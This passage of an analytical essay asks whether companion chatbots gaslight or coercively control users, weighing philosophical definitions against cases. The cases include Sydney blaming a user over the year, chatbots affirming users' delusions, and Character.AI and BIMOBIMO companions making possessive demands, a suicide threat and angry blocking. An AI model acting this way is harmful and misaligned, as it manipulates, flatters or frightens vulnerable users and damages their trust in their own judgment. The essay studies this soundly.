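Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states have the same lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so these suits are closer to one accusation than to eight independent ones.

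OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has denied the intention, writing that ChatGPT should be able to act like a friend if the user wants that, but "not because we are usage-maxxing". Fraser and colleagues are skeptical, because OpenAI had restored the chatbot's warmth after users complained. But a company would have done that whether it wanted to give customers what they asked for or to keep them hooked. Records of what OpenAI's managers measured and rewarded would be better evidence of its motive.

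### When the company changes or ends the relationship

A provider's power is easiest to see when it changes or deletes a companion. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man named Butterworth and his Replika companion of three years, Lily Rose. Their relationship had become romantic and then sexual, and they were designated as married in the app. In early February 2023, Lily Rose began to rebuff him because the company had removed erotic role-play.

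Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company did not yet know how to make unfiltered conversations safe for everyone. Users replied that advertisements promising erotic content had lured them in, and they collected the advertisements as proof, according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users called their altered companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized", and cites earlier research that found depression and traumatic reactions. In late March the company restored erotic chats for people who had joined before February.

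Voinea and colleagues mention the same update as an example of responsible control, because Replika had been sexually harassing users. Both descriptions are fair, since the update protected people who had kept refusing Replika's advances but also took something important from people like Butterworth.

The Soulmate app shut down in September 2023. Its users had a few days' notice, during which the communication researcher Jaime Banks (2024) recruited 58 of them for a study with open-ended questions. Most described the loss as a death, either metaphorically or literally. One man, whom Scientific American calls Mike, said he felt he was losing the love of his life. Syracuse University, where Banks works, reports that a few users were only disappointed while others were deeply distraught. The users volunteered through an online forum, so the study probably overrepresents people who cared a great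 deal.

These cases show that companies have this power and that using it can hurt people badly, but they do not show abuse. An abusive partner who threatens to leave usually wants something, such as an apology or obedience. Replika and Soulmate demanded nothing from their users. The comparison would be much closer if a company warned attached users that their companion would disappear unless they bought a more expensive plan.

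Users suffer similar losses from decisions that have nothing to do with profit. In July 2026 new Chinese rules banned services that "induce emotional dependence", and Sixth Tone reports that Alibaba and ByteDance scrapped their chatbots' companion features the same day. Some young users described Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors as "absolute hell". Few people would call the Chinese government an abusive partner for making these rules, or call it abuse to keep children away from a risky product.

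Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who analyzed posts from five Reddit communities, found more signs of closure among users who had ended the relationship themselves. Having someone else decide when the relationship ends may therefore be part of the harm, although people who choose to leave may have been less attached to begin with. Leaving by choice can also hurt. A married man who uninstalled his app because he was spending too much time with a fictional knight wrote that he felt empty and broken.

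They also found that users tend to separate the companion from the technology that runs it. Calling a companion "lobotomized" treats it as a loved one whom someone else has injured. On this reading, Butterworth was complaining that the company had come between him and Lily Rose. A user who thinks this way may agree that the company has too much power but reject the idea that it used the affection itself as a tool.

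Pettit's work on political freedom offers a better argument for the view. He holds that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's life at will, even without using it, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated. By that standard, a provider that can rewrite someone's closest confidant overnight has a troubling power over that person even if it never makes a harmful change. Users can limit this power by leaving. Most of the people in Banks's study saved their companions' personas to recreate them on other platforms, though another provider then had the same power over the copy.

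### Revenue and domination

Critics can reply that a company seeking revenue doesn't want to dominate anyone. A controlling husband wants this particular woman to obey him, whereas a company can earn the same revenue from a different subscriber.

A financial motive doesn't rule out abuse, however. A man who cuts his wife off from her friends so that she keeps handing over her wages is controlling her, even if he only wants the money. He knows her, whereas a product team sees only that one version of the chatbot kept more subscribers than another. But people can deliberately wrong someone they have never heard of. A taxi driver who decides to overcharge anyone who looks lost intends to cheat the next confused tourist, whoever that is. A team that chose a clingy farewell because it works on people who feel guilty would also be exploiting each of those people, and the chatbot's memory would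 help tailor the message to each one.

This reply works better for coercive control than for gaslighting. A company may profit if a user sees less of her friends or finds it hard to stop using the chatbot. It usually has no stake in whether she trusts her own memory, and none of the proposed corporate motives resembles the gaslighter's need to leave her with no basis for disagreeing.

### Characters that users write

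A second objection is that the company often didn't write the character. Another user created the possessive boyfriend who objected to the dress. Voinea and colleagues describe a 28-year-old woman, Ayrin, who instructed ChatGPT to be "dominant, possessive, and protective yet sweet and naughty". If its replies were possessive, she had asked for that, and calling OpenAI her abuser would ignore her choice.

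In the case of the dress, the persona's author may share the blame, though writing a troubled character for a story is not the same as wanting to frighten a stranger. But Character.AI trained the model that played the part, offered the character to someone who hadn't read its description, and could have removed it. The company may not know what every character is like, but if users keep reporting that one frightens them, it can no longer blame the persona's author. Its responsibility therefore depends heavily on what users had reported and how it responded. This argument supports a charge of negligence, but calling the company an abuser would require more, such as evidence that it promoted possessive characters because they kept people subscribed.

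### Engaging products

The analogy could also be too broad. If making a product hard to put down is abuse, most of the entertainment industry is abusive. Television series end on cliffhangers, games reward daily visits, and fans grieve when a studio cancels a show they love.

Companions do differ from television in that they can address each user individually. A cliffhanger makes viewers curious about a story, but a companion that says it was lonely makes a user feel that she has neglected someone. It can also use what she has confided, and it can discourage her from seeing people who might tell her to stop using it, for example by saying that her brother doesn't really know her.

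But most use of companions doesn't look like captivity. In an MIT survey of 404 regular users, reported by Scientific American, only 15 percent logged on every day, and more than 90 percent said their sessions lasted less than an hour. The psychologist Rose Guingrich asked dozens of people who had never had a companion to use one for three weeks, and compared them with people who used word-puzzle apps. Her early results showed no sign of dependency and some improvement in self-esteem. Three weeks is short, and people assigned to an app may differ from those who seek one out. Still, these results count against calling every companion company an abuser merely because it sells affection. That accusation requires evidence of particular conduct, such as keeping a farewell message because it made people feel too guilty to leave.

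## Do chatbot conversations meet the definitions of gaslighting?

In Abramson's definition, a gaslighter needs to silence one particular person, and nobody has shown that a chatbot has such a need. Other philosophers have broader definitions: some require only a deliberate falsehood, and some allow that people can gaslight others while meaning well. Chatbots are more likely to meet these definitions, though much depends on the conversation, such as whether the chatbot contradicts a user about the date or tells him that he is a prophet.

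### Three exchanges

Sydney's argument with a user about the year is the best-known possible example of gaslighting by a chatbot. The chatbot insisted that it was still 2022, suggested that the user's phone was at fault, and called the user confused and rude.

*A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026), a guide to finding privacy risks in AI products, describes a hypothetical workplace chatbot that answers employees' questions about company policy and their remaining vacation days. The chatbot tells an employee that her leave is approved and later denies having said so, which the paper calls effectively "gaslighting" her about whether the conversation happened. The case is realistic, because a chatbot has no record of an approval that its software never saved.

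In the remaining exchange, a chatbot tells a man that he is a prophet. Christian Madison's family allege that ChatGPT told her something similar. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) reports a Reddit user's account of a friend with existing mental health problems who developed psychosis over several months of using ChatGPT. The friend shared long AI-written texts about quantum loopholes and alternate realities, and came to believe they were a prophet. A user might welcome such a message, or he might say, as Michael Lines did, that he is worried about being delusional, and the difference matters for several of the definitions.

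### What the gaslighter wants and knows

Spear (2019), in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, agrees with Abramson that a gaslighter must aim to destroy the other person's standing to challenge him. But Spear thinks Abramson's emphasis on emotional pressure neglects the role of evidence. In *Gaslight*, Gregory fabricates the evidence against Paula's memory, but she reasons sensibly from it. Spear adds that every gaslighter implicitly claims to see the situation better than his victim, since he can't call her view crazy without suggesting that his own is sounder. This works only if she trusts him. If she decided that he was the confused one, he might still bully her, but he couldn't change what she thought of herself.

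Spear contrasts the victim's position with a disagreement between equals. If two friends split a restaurant bill and get different totals, both have a reason to check their sums. A gaslighter disputes whether his victim's mind is reliable, and she can't settle the question without relying on that same mind. She also can't simply refuse to listen, because sometimes the other person is right. To the victim, gaslighting can look just like a close friend's warning that her recent forgetfulness could be a sign of Alzheimer's disease.

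The philosopher Cynthia Stark (not Evan Stark, who wrote about coercive control) describes two gaslighting tactics in *Gaslighting, Misogyny, and Psychological Oppression* (2019). In her example, Norm is always late to meet his friend Robin. When Robin complains, Norm dodges the evidence, which Stark calls sidestepping. He also blames a defect in Robin, which she calls displacement, by saying that Robin is too sensitive and has a problem with time. Eventually Robin starts to wonder whether Norm is right.

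For Stark, Norm is gaslighting Robin only if Robin's complaint is justifiable and his denial isn't. If a bug in his calendar app had recorded their meetings at later times, he would wrongly believe he was punctual, but he wouldn't be gaslighting Robin, because he would have evidence for his denial. Stark also treats gaslighting as a form of manipulation, and holds that a manipulator always has an aim, even if he is unaware of it.

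McDonald's definition of gaslighting requires deliberate misrepresentation but not an aim to undermine the victim, so a liar can gaslight someone without meaning to. One of her examples is Squealer, the pigs' spokesman in George Orwell's *Animal Farm*. The animals once agreed that none of them would sleep in a bed. After the pigs move into the farmhouse, the words "with sheets" appear on the wall where the rule is written, and Squealer makes the other animals doubt their memories by telling them that there was never a rule against beds. He also makes them doubt that they understood the word "bed" by telling them that it just means a place to sleep, so a pile of straw counts. McDonald calls this communicative gaslighting because it attacks people's trust in their ability to use and interpret language.

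### Gaslighting in good faith

Paul-Mikhail Podosky thinks even honest remarks can be gaslighting. In an example that McDonald reports, a woman says that a man brushed against her bottom, and a colleague replies in good faith, "I'm sure it was innocent." If she hears such replies repeatedly, she may come to doubt her ability to interpret what happens to her. Podosky counts a good-faith remark as gaslighting only if it is likely to cause such doubt because the listener belongs to a marginalized group whose members are already disposed to doubt themselves. McDonald worries that this may count blameless people as gaslighters. She concludes that there are several kinds of gaslighting, which differ morally.

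Most definitions of gaslighting describe victims who fear that they are going mad, but Manne (2023), in *Moral Gaslighting*, thinks gaslighters can also make people fear that they are bad. A woman she knows suspected that her partner, a recovering alcoholic, was drinking again. He denied it, said that her mistrust was undermining his recovery, and warned that he would relapse if she didn't believe him. For months she doubted her judgment and her character, until he admitted that she had been right. He had acted out of shame, not malice, and never suggested that she was crazy.

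Manne defines gaslighting as making people feel fundamentally defective, such as morally or rationally, for having beliefs, feelings, desires or other mental states to which they are entitled. The definition doesn't require intent. An actor named Rob remembered breaking his arm as a child, but his family had sincerely forgotten and insisted that it hadn't happened. His mother, a nurse, said she would have remembered, and his father produced photographs from later that summer in which Rob had no cast. Hospital records eventually proved Rob right.

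Manne writes that her definition has "no technical need" for an agent, so it seems to allow for gaslighting by chatbots. She argues that social structures can gaslight people, for instance when a culture makes women ashamed to report sexual assault. She is less consistent when she distinguishes gaslighting from manipulation, because she describes gaslighting as *aimed* at controlling what someone thinks or feels, which suggests an agent. Her examples of structural gaslighting also depend on the attitudes of many people, so they don't show that a single program with no attitudes could gaslight someone.

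### Gaslighting as a dilemma

Kirk-Giannini's account is the most exact. The victim faces a dilemma, because she must either trust the gaslighter and doubt her own competence, or trust herself and conclude that someone she relied on is unreliable or worse. In the original 2023 version, which Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, restates, person A gaslights person B about a statement *p* if and only if all of the following hold:

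- A intentionally communicates *p* to B.
- B knows, and A is in a position to know, that if *p* is true, B has good reason to think she lacks basic epistemic competence in some area.
- A does not correctly believe *p* with the justification that knowledge requires, and does not believe in that way that B is incompetent in that area.
- B gives significant weight to what A tells her.

"Basic epistemic competence" means an ability such as seeing what is in front of you, rather than a specialist skill. Kirk-Giannini included it to keep ordinary disagreements from counting as gaslighting. A paleontologist who calls a colleague's theory about dinosaurs implausible gives the colleague no reason to doubt her sight or memory.

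Hill (2024), in *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement*, gives an example that this restriction wrongly excludes. Paula, a philosopher, says that people in her field ignore her because she is a woman, and supports this claim with advanced statistics. Her peers know she is right. They tell her that women have all the basic abilities but can't do advanced statistical reasoning, and she begins to wonder whether this is true. This looks like a clear case of gaslighting, even though the ability they attack isn't basic.

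Kirk-Giannini accepts the objection and deletes the word "basic". To exclude ordinary disagreements, he now requires that *p*, if true, would be strong evidence of incompetence, and he calls such a statement a strong challenge. Even excellent mathematicians make slips in long calculations, so telling one she has made a mistake is a weak challenge. But people with normal sight don't mistake a large yellow vase for a blue one in good light, so someone who tries to persuade you that the yellow vase in front of you is blue is gaslighting you, even if he says nothing about your eyes. If Paula's peers had told her only that her statistics must have gone wrong somewhere, Kirk-Giannini thinks they would have been bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, not gaslighting. He leaves open exactly what makes a challenge strong.

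People call this account "anti-intentionalist" because the gaslighter need not intend to manipulate or undermine anyone. But A must still intend to communicate *p*. People usually meet this requirement when they speak, but a parrot that said "You imagined it" would not, so it would not be gaslighting its owner. Whether a chatbot can meet the requirement depends partly on whether a trained system can have aims.

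Extending Kirk-Giannini's definition to chatbots by deleting the word "intentionally" would also require changing one of its exemptions. The definition exempts speakers who know that what they say is true, so a doctor who correctly tells a patient that her memory is failing isn't gaslighting her. A chatbot without beliefs could never qualify for this exemption. Without the word "intentionally", it would count as a gaslighter even if it accurately told a trusting user that her memory was failing. The current definition avoids this absurd result because a system without beliefs presumably has no intentions either. The revised exemption could perhaps depend on whether the available evidence supported the chatbot's statement.

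### The verdicts

| Account | Sydney and the year | Leave approved, then denied | "You are a prophet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spear | No: no known aim, and the user did not trust it | No, unless someone wants her to doubt herself | No: it raises his confidence |
| Cynthia Stark | No: both tactics, but no known aim | No: a missing record is like the calendar bug | No: it agrees with him |
| McDonald | No: no sign of a deliberate falsehood | Only if someone altered the record | No: it does not attack his self-trust |
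| Podosky | Perhaps, for a user whom others treat as forgetful | Perhaps, for an employee whom people often disbelieve | No |
| Manne | An attempt at most | Yes, if it makes her feel forgetful or dishonest | Only if it shames him for doubting |
| Kirk-Giannini, revised | No: the user gave it little weight | Yes, if the chatbot communicates intentionally | Only if it also tells him he cannot judge his own mind, and communicates intentionally |

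Sydney's wrong year closely resembles the yellow vase. Adults seldom get the year wrong, and doctors ask for the date when they test patients for confusion. Sydney also used both of Stark's tactics when it dismissed the evidence of the user's phone and then found fault with the user. But the user in the screenshots didn't believe Sydney, kept arguing, and could check the date in a second. An elderly user already worried about her memory might have reacted very differently, and on Podosky's or Kirk-Giannini's view, that could change whether the same words count as gaslighting.

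Scholars disagree about whether failed gaslighting counts as gaslighting. Adair argues that the tactics must have an effect such as self-doubt, because otherwise mere disagreement or dismissal would qualify. *Workplace gaslighting* treats the behavior as essential and self-doubt as a possible result, depending on how much power the target thinks the other person has. Manne allows for targets who never become victims, but thinks the criticism must have some force. Criticism from a search engine that calls a user rude has very little. Looking at behavior makes sense for a company testing a chatbot before release, when there are no victims yet, but Adair's standard is better for deciding what happened to a particular user.

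The leave exchange comes closest to gaslighting. The employee remembers a definite answer to a simple question, so if the chatbot never gave it, something has gone wrong with her memory. She also has good reason to give weight to the company's own system. Her position resembles Rob's, except that an official record takes the place of his mother. If she had already booked flights, she might also worry that her manager would think she was lying, and the case would then meet Manne's definition.

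On the other accounts, whether this is gaslighting depends on the people behind the chatbot. If the software failed to save the approval, the case resembles Norm's faulty calendar. But a manager who deleted the record and let the chatbot deny the approval would be doing what Squealer did. McDonald's definition would then apply to the manager, with the chatbot as the tool. The chatbot's wording also matters, because "I have no record of approving that" leaves open that the system is at fault, whereas "I never approved that" implies that the employee misremembers.

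The prophet exchange is the most dangerous of the three, but it fits the definitions of gaslighting least well. If the man were a prophet, he would have no reason to distrust his mind. None of the six accounts treats this kind of praise as gaslighting, even when it is false.

Suppose he writes that he may be delusional, and the chatbot answers that he isn't. That is a weak challenge in Kirk-Giannini's sense, because people often misjudge their own mental health and one such mistake doesn't show general incompetence. The challenge would be much stronger if the chatbot told him that his doubts were only fear and that he couldn't trust them. Manne's account would apply if the chatbot made him feel faithless for doubting, since he was entitled to his doubts. She also holds that nobody can gaslight a person out of a belief they aren't entitled to, such as a conspiracy theory. On her view, a chatbot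 that tried to talk him out of believing he is a prophet would not be gaslighting him.

### How people learn to distrust themselves

Klein, Wood and Bartz (2025), in *A theoretical framework for studying the phenomenon of gaslighting*, base their account of how gaslighting works on the victim on prediction error minimization, the idea that the mind constantly predicts what will happen and adjusts its expectations when it is wrong. People expect those they love to behave in certain ways. When a gaslighter does something surprising, the victim looks for an explanation. According to Klein, quoted in McGill University's *Researchers delve into how gaslighting works* (2025), the gaslighter then suggests that the surprise is due to the victim's poor grip on reality, and repeats this until the victim has absorbed the idea.

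Trust makes gaslighting possible. People rely on those close to them to confirm who they are and what is going on, which gives a partner what Klein and colleagues call "epistemic leverage". These researchers think the victim's mind is working normally in an abnormal situation. Klein says gaslighting could happen to anyone who trusts the wrong person.

Klein describes gaslighters as "making use of that surprise" to direct what their targets learn, which sounds deliberate, but the learning happens entirely in the victim. It requires a surprise, an explanation that blames her, repetition and trust, none of which depends on what the other party wants. A chatbot that regularly contradicted a trusting user and blamed her memory could meet all these conditions. A faulty calendar app that moved her appointments might also make her doubt herself, but unlike a chatbot, it wouldn't tell her that she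 was the problem.

The theory therefore explains how a chatbot could have the same effect as a gaslighter, but not whether the word "gaslighting" should apply. It is still largely a proposal, and Klein hopes future research will validate its parts. If it is right, a single quarrel with Sydney or a single denial about leave should do little lasting harm. Years with a companion that often misstated what a user had told it, and corrected her when she objected, would be more worrying. The prophet exchange involves the same dependence on a trusted source, but the man comes to believe that he is special, not that he is incompetent.

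### How often chatbots undermine or affirm users

Some real complaints resemble the leave exchange. One Reddit user reported that when they caught ChatGPT in a fabrication, it replied, "I apologize, you misunderstood that." Noshin and Sultana, who paraphrased the posts to protect people's identities, classified this as blaming users for the model's limitations. It also resembles McDonald's communicative gaslighting, since the reply attributes the problem to the user's reading rather than to what the program wrote, though nothing indicates that anyone misrepresented the text on purpose.

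Another user argued with ChatGPT, which repeatedly sent links to a mental health crisis hotline, until Gemini confirmed that ChatGPT was wrong. Noshin and Sultana interpret the links as suggesting that the user was mentally ill for insisting on accuracy. That would be a striking example of displacement, but an automatic safety feature could also have sent the links in response to an angry message.

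They write that such replies caused users to doubt themselves. The posts they print don't really show this, because both users were sure ChatGPT was wrong, and one went to some trouble to prove it. People who had lost confidence in their judgment would probably be less likely to post a complaint.

The researchers' figures don't show which direction of harm is more common. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on the largest ChatGPT forum they considered, and used keyword matching to estimate that 2.56 percent of the discussion concerned delusions. They give no figure for ChatGPT blaming users. They also searched with 73 terms chosen for their similarity to "sycophancy", which would favor posts about a chatbot that agrees too much.

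In the severe cases that researchers have collected, chatbots tended to affirm users' beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 cases, documented by the Human Line Project, in which long conversations left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzes conversations supplied by people who said that a chatbot had harmed them. In many of these conversations, the user came to think that the chatbot was conscious or had unlocked superhuman intelligence. The study cites psychological models in which an overvalued idea can become a delusion when uncritical validation replaces the usual testing against other people's views.

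But neither collection is representative, and a project that gathers cases of delusional confidence will find few people who lost confidence. Only two of the 114 donated companion conversations that Nguyen and colleagues coded showed undermined self-trust. Gaslighting in the strict sense may well be the rarer problem, but the evidence is limited.

### Whether inflated confidence can destroy self-trust

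A person can be certain of a false belief without being bad at reasoning. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* models users who are ideal Bayesians, meaning that they revise their confidence in an idea by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given their assumptions. It describes how a sycophantic chatbot could lead even these users into a delusional spiral.

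A simplified calculation shows how quickly a chatbot's agreement can raise someone's confidence. Suppose a man gives himself a 1 percent chance of having made a great discovery. He assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to encourage him if he has made it as if he hasn't, and he treats each encouraging reply as separate evidence. Each reply then doubles the odds, which start at 1 to 99. After ten replies they are 1,024 to 99, and he is about 91 percent sure. His arithmetic is correct, but if the chatbot would have encouraged him anyway, its replies were not evidence and he should have stayed at 1 percent. Stopping the chatbot from making things up might not be enough to protect him, since it could still select only true facts that support his idea.

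Like Paula, this man reasons properly from misleading evidence supplied by a source he trusted. She wrongly comes to doubt her own mind, however, while he overestimates his discovery.

Confidence in one belief also differs from epistemic self-trust, which is trust in one's senses, memory and reasoning in general. Someone convinced that he is a prophet may have lost much of that trust, because he has to set aside his memories of an ordinary life, his sense that something is wrong, and perhaps his habit of asking friends what they think. If he believes he is a prophet mainly because the chatbot keeps saying so, he has moved his trust from himself to the chatbot.

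Milder cases show this more clearly. In another account from Noshin and Sultana, a Reddit user describes a partner who calls ChatGPT "Chad" and asks it for reassurance all day. He asks it to explain his feelings and confirm that he is making good choices about food. When his therapist told him to stop, he became angry and talked about canceling his next appointment. The chatbot may never have contradicted him, but he needs its approval for what he eats, so he doesn't have much confidence in his own judgment. He could have been this anxious before he used ChatGPT, and the story comes from a worried partner, but it shows that constant agreement and low self-trust can occur together.

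People can also lose trust in themselves after a delusion ends. A man who recovers and realizes he was wrong about being Jesus may find it hard to trust his mind again. But he has good reason to doubt himself, because he did lose touch with reality, whereas gaslighting makes people doubt themselves without good reason. The chatbot may have helped cause lasting damage to his self-trust, but calling that gaslighting would stretch the word too far.

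### Tightlacing

The concept of tightlacing describes some of these cases better. In *Tightlacing and Abusive Normative Address*, Edlich and Archer (2023) define it as "intentionally or foreseeably" giving someone a mistaken idea of themselves that licenses excessive demands on them. They name it after the practice of lacing a corset so tightly that it reshapes the body.

In Edlich and Archer's main example, a ten-year-old boy comes to dinner angry about a teacher. Later his father tells him that his mother is already tired and troubled, and that he should keep his "ridiculous anger" to himself. The father never claims that children can control their feelings perfectly, but his demand makes sense only if they can. Edlich and Archer call this hidden assumption a presupposition, and think it is harder to reject than an open claim because the listener may never notice it. The boy is devastated,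 and they think he is likely to start suppressing his feelings.

They distinguish tightlacing from gaslighting by its target. Gaslighting attacks people's trust in their ability to know things, while tightlacing attacks their sense of who they are and how they are entitled to behave. The boy still believes that his teacher criticized him, but he may well conclude that a good son wouldn't be angry about it.

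A man who believes he is a prophet is badly mistaken about himself, and he may feel bound by unreasonable demands, such as to spread a message, give up his job or ignore his need for sleep. The reply that Michael Lines's lawyers quote, telling him to "step out, to detach, and to let go", would be an extreme example if he took it as a demand on the person he believed himself to be. Tightlacing also doesn't require the victim to lose confidence, so it avoids the main difficulty with calling these cases gaslighting.

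The concept of gaslighting also fits poorly when the chatbot makes no demands. A chatbot that tells a mediocre poet she is a genius gives her a mistaken idea of herself, but if she merely enjoys the praise, it has only flattered her. The concept also fits awkwardly when the user's mistake is mainly about the chatbot. One woman in the donated conversations felt guilty for neglecting her companion. If its messages had led her to believe that it suffered without her, they would have placed an excessive demand on her, but by misrepresenting the chatbot rather than her.

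Tightlacing is easier to apply to chatbots than most accounts of gaslighting are, because its definition includes the word "foreseeably". Edlich and Archer include people who mean well and people who don't realize what they are doing, and exclude only effects that nobody could have foreseen, such as those due to a victim's unusual dispositions. The company that releases a chatbot can foresee effects even if the chatbot can't. A user's strange reaction to a harmless compliment would not count, but the effect is much harder to call unforeseeable when a user has said that he has bipolar disorder and the chatbot then tells him that he is Jesus.

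## Do companion chatbots control users as abusive partners do?

Coercive control should be easier to check for than gaslighting, because it shows in what people do as well as in what they think of themselves. In an essay reprinted in *NEW Coercive Control* (Post, 2010), Evan Stark calls coercive control a "liberty crime" and argues that a man's acts matter less than what his partner can no longer do for herself. Stark's clients included women who had to answer the phone by the third ring, write down every penny they spent, or vacuum "till you can see the lines", with an "or else" attached to each rule.

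Stark's distinction between coercion and control, as Stark and Hester restate it, is that coercion uses force or threats to get a particular response, while control compels obedience indirectly, by depriving, exploiting or commanding someone. A man who threatens to hit his wife if she goes out is coercing her, but if he has taken her wages and car keys, he is controlling her and may not need the threat. Stark and Hester estimate that perhaps a third of cases involve no notable violence, so a chatbot's lack of a body does not rule out its controlling users as an abusive partner does.

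*Development and Validation of a Coercive Control Measure for Intimate Partner Violence* (Dutton, Goodman and Schmidt, 2005) presents a questionnaire that divides coercion into parts. One partner makes a demand, credibly threatens a bad consequence for refusing, and checks whether the other has complied. The consequence may be a punishment or the loss of something the other person values. The researchers tested the questionnaire on 757 adults in Boston and Washington, some of whom had abused a partner or suffered abuse. People who reported more threats of this kind also reported more fear and more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after the researchers accounted for other abuse.

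Many definitions require that the abuser means to control. Women for Women France, a campaigning organization, calls coercive control "an intentional act or pattern". AIFS's *What the research evidence tells us about coercive control victimisation*, an Australian review, omits "intentional" from its definition but still describes behavior used "to control" a partner. Dutton and colleagues left open whether behavior could be coercively controlling without intent, and pointed out that the only test of a leading theory about motives had measured tactics rather than motives. Their own scales also measure tactics, such as demands, threats and surveillance. A user could answer many of the scales' questions about a chatbot, but the answers would not show whether the chatbot had any intentions.

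### Demands and monitoring

The most detailed evidence comes from Chen and Hiniker, who interviewed sixteen people from seven countries for an average of 66 minutes each. All had begun their chatbot relationships by the age of 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats, following prompts that asked for examples such as a bedtime conversation or a task they had done with the chatbot. The researchers could therefore read what some of the chatbots had written, but mostly only the passages participants chose to share.

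Dutton and colleagues' list of 48 demands includes "wearing certain clothes", leaving the house, answering the phone and seeing friends. The companion that told a young woman to change out of her dress made the first of these demands almost word for word. But Chen and Hiniker do not report whether she changed, which is the most important fact for judging whether the exchange was coercive control. If she wore the dress and had a good time, the companion insulted her but did not restrict her.

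The case of another 21-year-old woman offers better evidence of a changed life. She had both a boyfriend and a companion on Character.AI. When she mentioned the boyfriend, the companion asked why she had another man. She started calling him "my boy best friend", and its replies became a little warmer. Later, when she visited his city, it sent notifications to her phone asking where she was and why she was with someone else, and wrote, "I could be better."

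Abusive partners monitor people to enforce their demands. One of Stark's clients had to report her whereabouts whenever her boyfriend paged her, and if she went to the gym, he paged her to come home. Dutton and colleagues list thirteen forms of surveillance, including reading mail, checking a car's odometer and questioning the children. The companion's "Hey, where are you?" resembles the boyfriend's pages, but nothing suggests that it was tracking the user. Most likely, she had told it about the trip.

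Dutton and colleagues' list of responses to coercion also includes lying about having complied, and the user's change of wording comes close to that. In an abusive home such a lie can be dangerous, because the partner may check. Her companion could not check, and she continued the relationship with it without giving up the boyfriend. She shared no chat excerpts, so this account rests on her memory.

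In the last form of surveillance that Dutton and colleagues describe, a partner acts as if he knows what the other person is doing, though he hasn't checked. A chatbot can do this without access to the user's camera or location. Zhang and colleagues found Replika conversations in which the chatbot implied that it was watching the user. Someone who believed this might behave as though they were being watched. The company does hold a record of everything the user types, but no participant described a company using that record to make them obey.

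### Threats

An ordinary companion app can only send messages, so it could carry out only a few of the 31 threats on Dutton and colleagues' list. It could say something humiliating, frighten the user or end the relationship. An abusive partner can also keep someone from leaving the house, get her fired, take her children or report her to the immigration authorities. A chatbot with access to a user's email or bank account could do more than an ordinary app, but Chen and Hiniker's participants described no such case.

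Threatening suicide is also on the list. When the woman with the dress wanted to break up, her companion wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." An abusive partner who says this makes the other person feel responsible for a death, and he may carry out the threat. The companion could not, because the character had no life to end. Deleting her account wouldn't have ended the character either, since it belonged to another user, who had written it.

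Whether such a threat is credible depends partly on what "credible" means. CREVAWC (2022), a Canadian research center on violence against women and children, states that the threat must be *perceived* as credible. This standard is sensible, because a robber with a toy gun coerces a shopkeeper who thinks the gun is real. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's suicide threat can coerce a user who believes that the chatbot is alive and might die.

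The woman did not believe the threat, and it did not stop her from leaving. She said it scared her because suicide is not a light topic. Her fear was genuine, but it was closer to distress at hearing a painful subject used against her than to a belief that someone would die. A child, or someone in a psychotic episode, might well have believed the threat.

The character's origin weakens the comparison further. She had chosen it because it seemed like a gentleman at first. The person who designed it had presumably never heard of her and had nothing to gain from her staying, and so was not trying to control her. The suicide threat may simply have been a plausible line for a character written as mentally ill, though that doesn't excuse Character.AI for letting its model write it.

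A less dramatic case fits the model better. A 23-year-old woman who used the app BIMOBIMO told Chen and Hiniker that her AI boyfriend would angrily block her when they argued, and that she then had to win him back. Dutton and colleagues count withholding a meaningful reward as punishment, and the chatbot withheld the affection she wanted until she made an effort.

Winning him back also cost money. The app limited her free messages each day, and she said that "when you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast". It isn't clear that anyone planned this, since the limit applies to happy conversations too, and lovers' quarrels are common in the fiction that language models learn from. Still, of the cases in the study, this one comes closest to a demand backed by a consequence the chatbot could impose.

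### Isolation and degradation

An abusive partner may isolate someone by taking her phone, moving her away from her family or making a scene whenever friends visit. He may also do it through what he says, such as telling her that her sister has never really liked her. A chatbot can only talk, but that may be enough to isolate someone. The woman with the BIMOBIMO boyfriend said that when her parents opposed her going to a concert, he told her that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if nobody else understood her. The Raine family's lawsuit alleges a harsher version of this by ChatGPT.

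Other messages were less like an abusive partner's. A Replika companion assured a woman who worried about ending up alone that "you have me". When she later said she wanted to go out and talk to people, it agreed that she should and added that it would always be there for her. A jealous husband would be unlikely to encourage her to go. The reassurance may still have made it easier for her to stay in, but a close friend might have said the same thing.

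People can also lose touch with others without anyone trying to cut them off. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomized trial in which, for some groups, investing in an AI companion took time and energy away from human relationships. That harm is worth measuring, but a demanding job or a video game can also take up someone's evenings. Isolation as a tactic of control involves discouraging or punishing contact with other people, as the messages about the boyfriend did. A chatbot doesn't do this just by being available at midnight.

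Degradation is easier for a chatbot, because it often takes only words. Besides insulting the woman's looks, the companion that objected to the dress made sexual remarks during ordinary scenes such as cooking dinner, apologized when she told it to stop, and then started again. When another woman argued with her companion about turning every topic into sex, it answered that sexuality was part of its nature. These companions could not force sex on someone who refused, as an abusive partner can. But a woman is still being treated badly if she turns to a companion for affection and has to keep telling it to stop.

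Stark would also have noted that a chatbot lacks men's social position. He thought men's control over women worked partly because women already had less money and power, and because it enforced duties that society expected of them anyway, such as dressing and cooking in the right way. A chatbot can still repeat those demands, and a young woman who hears from one that her dress will attract attention may have heard the same from men whose opinions had consequences for her.

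### What happens when users say goodbye

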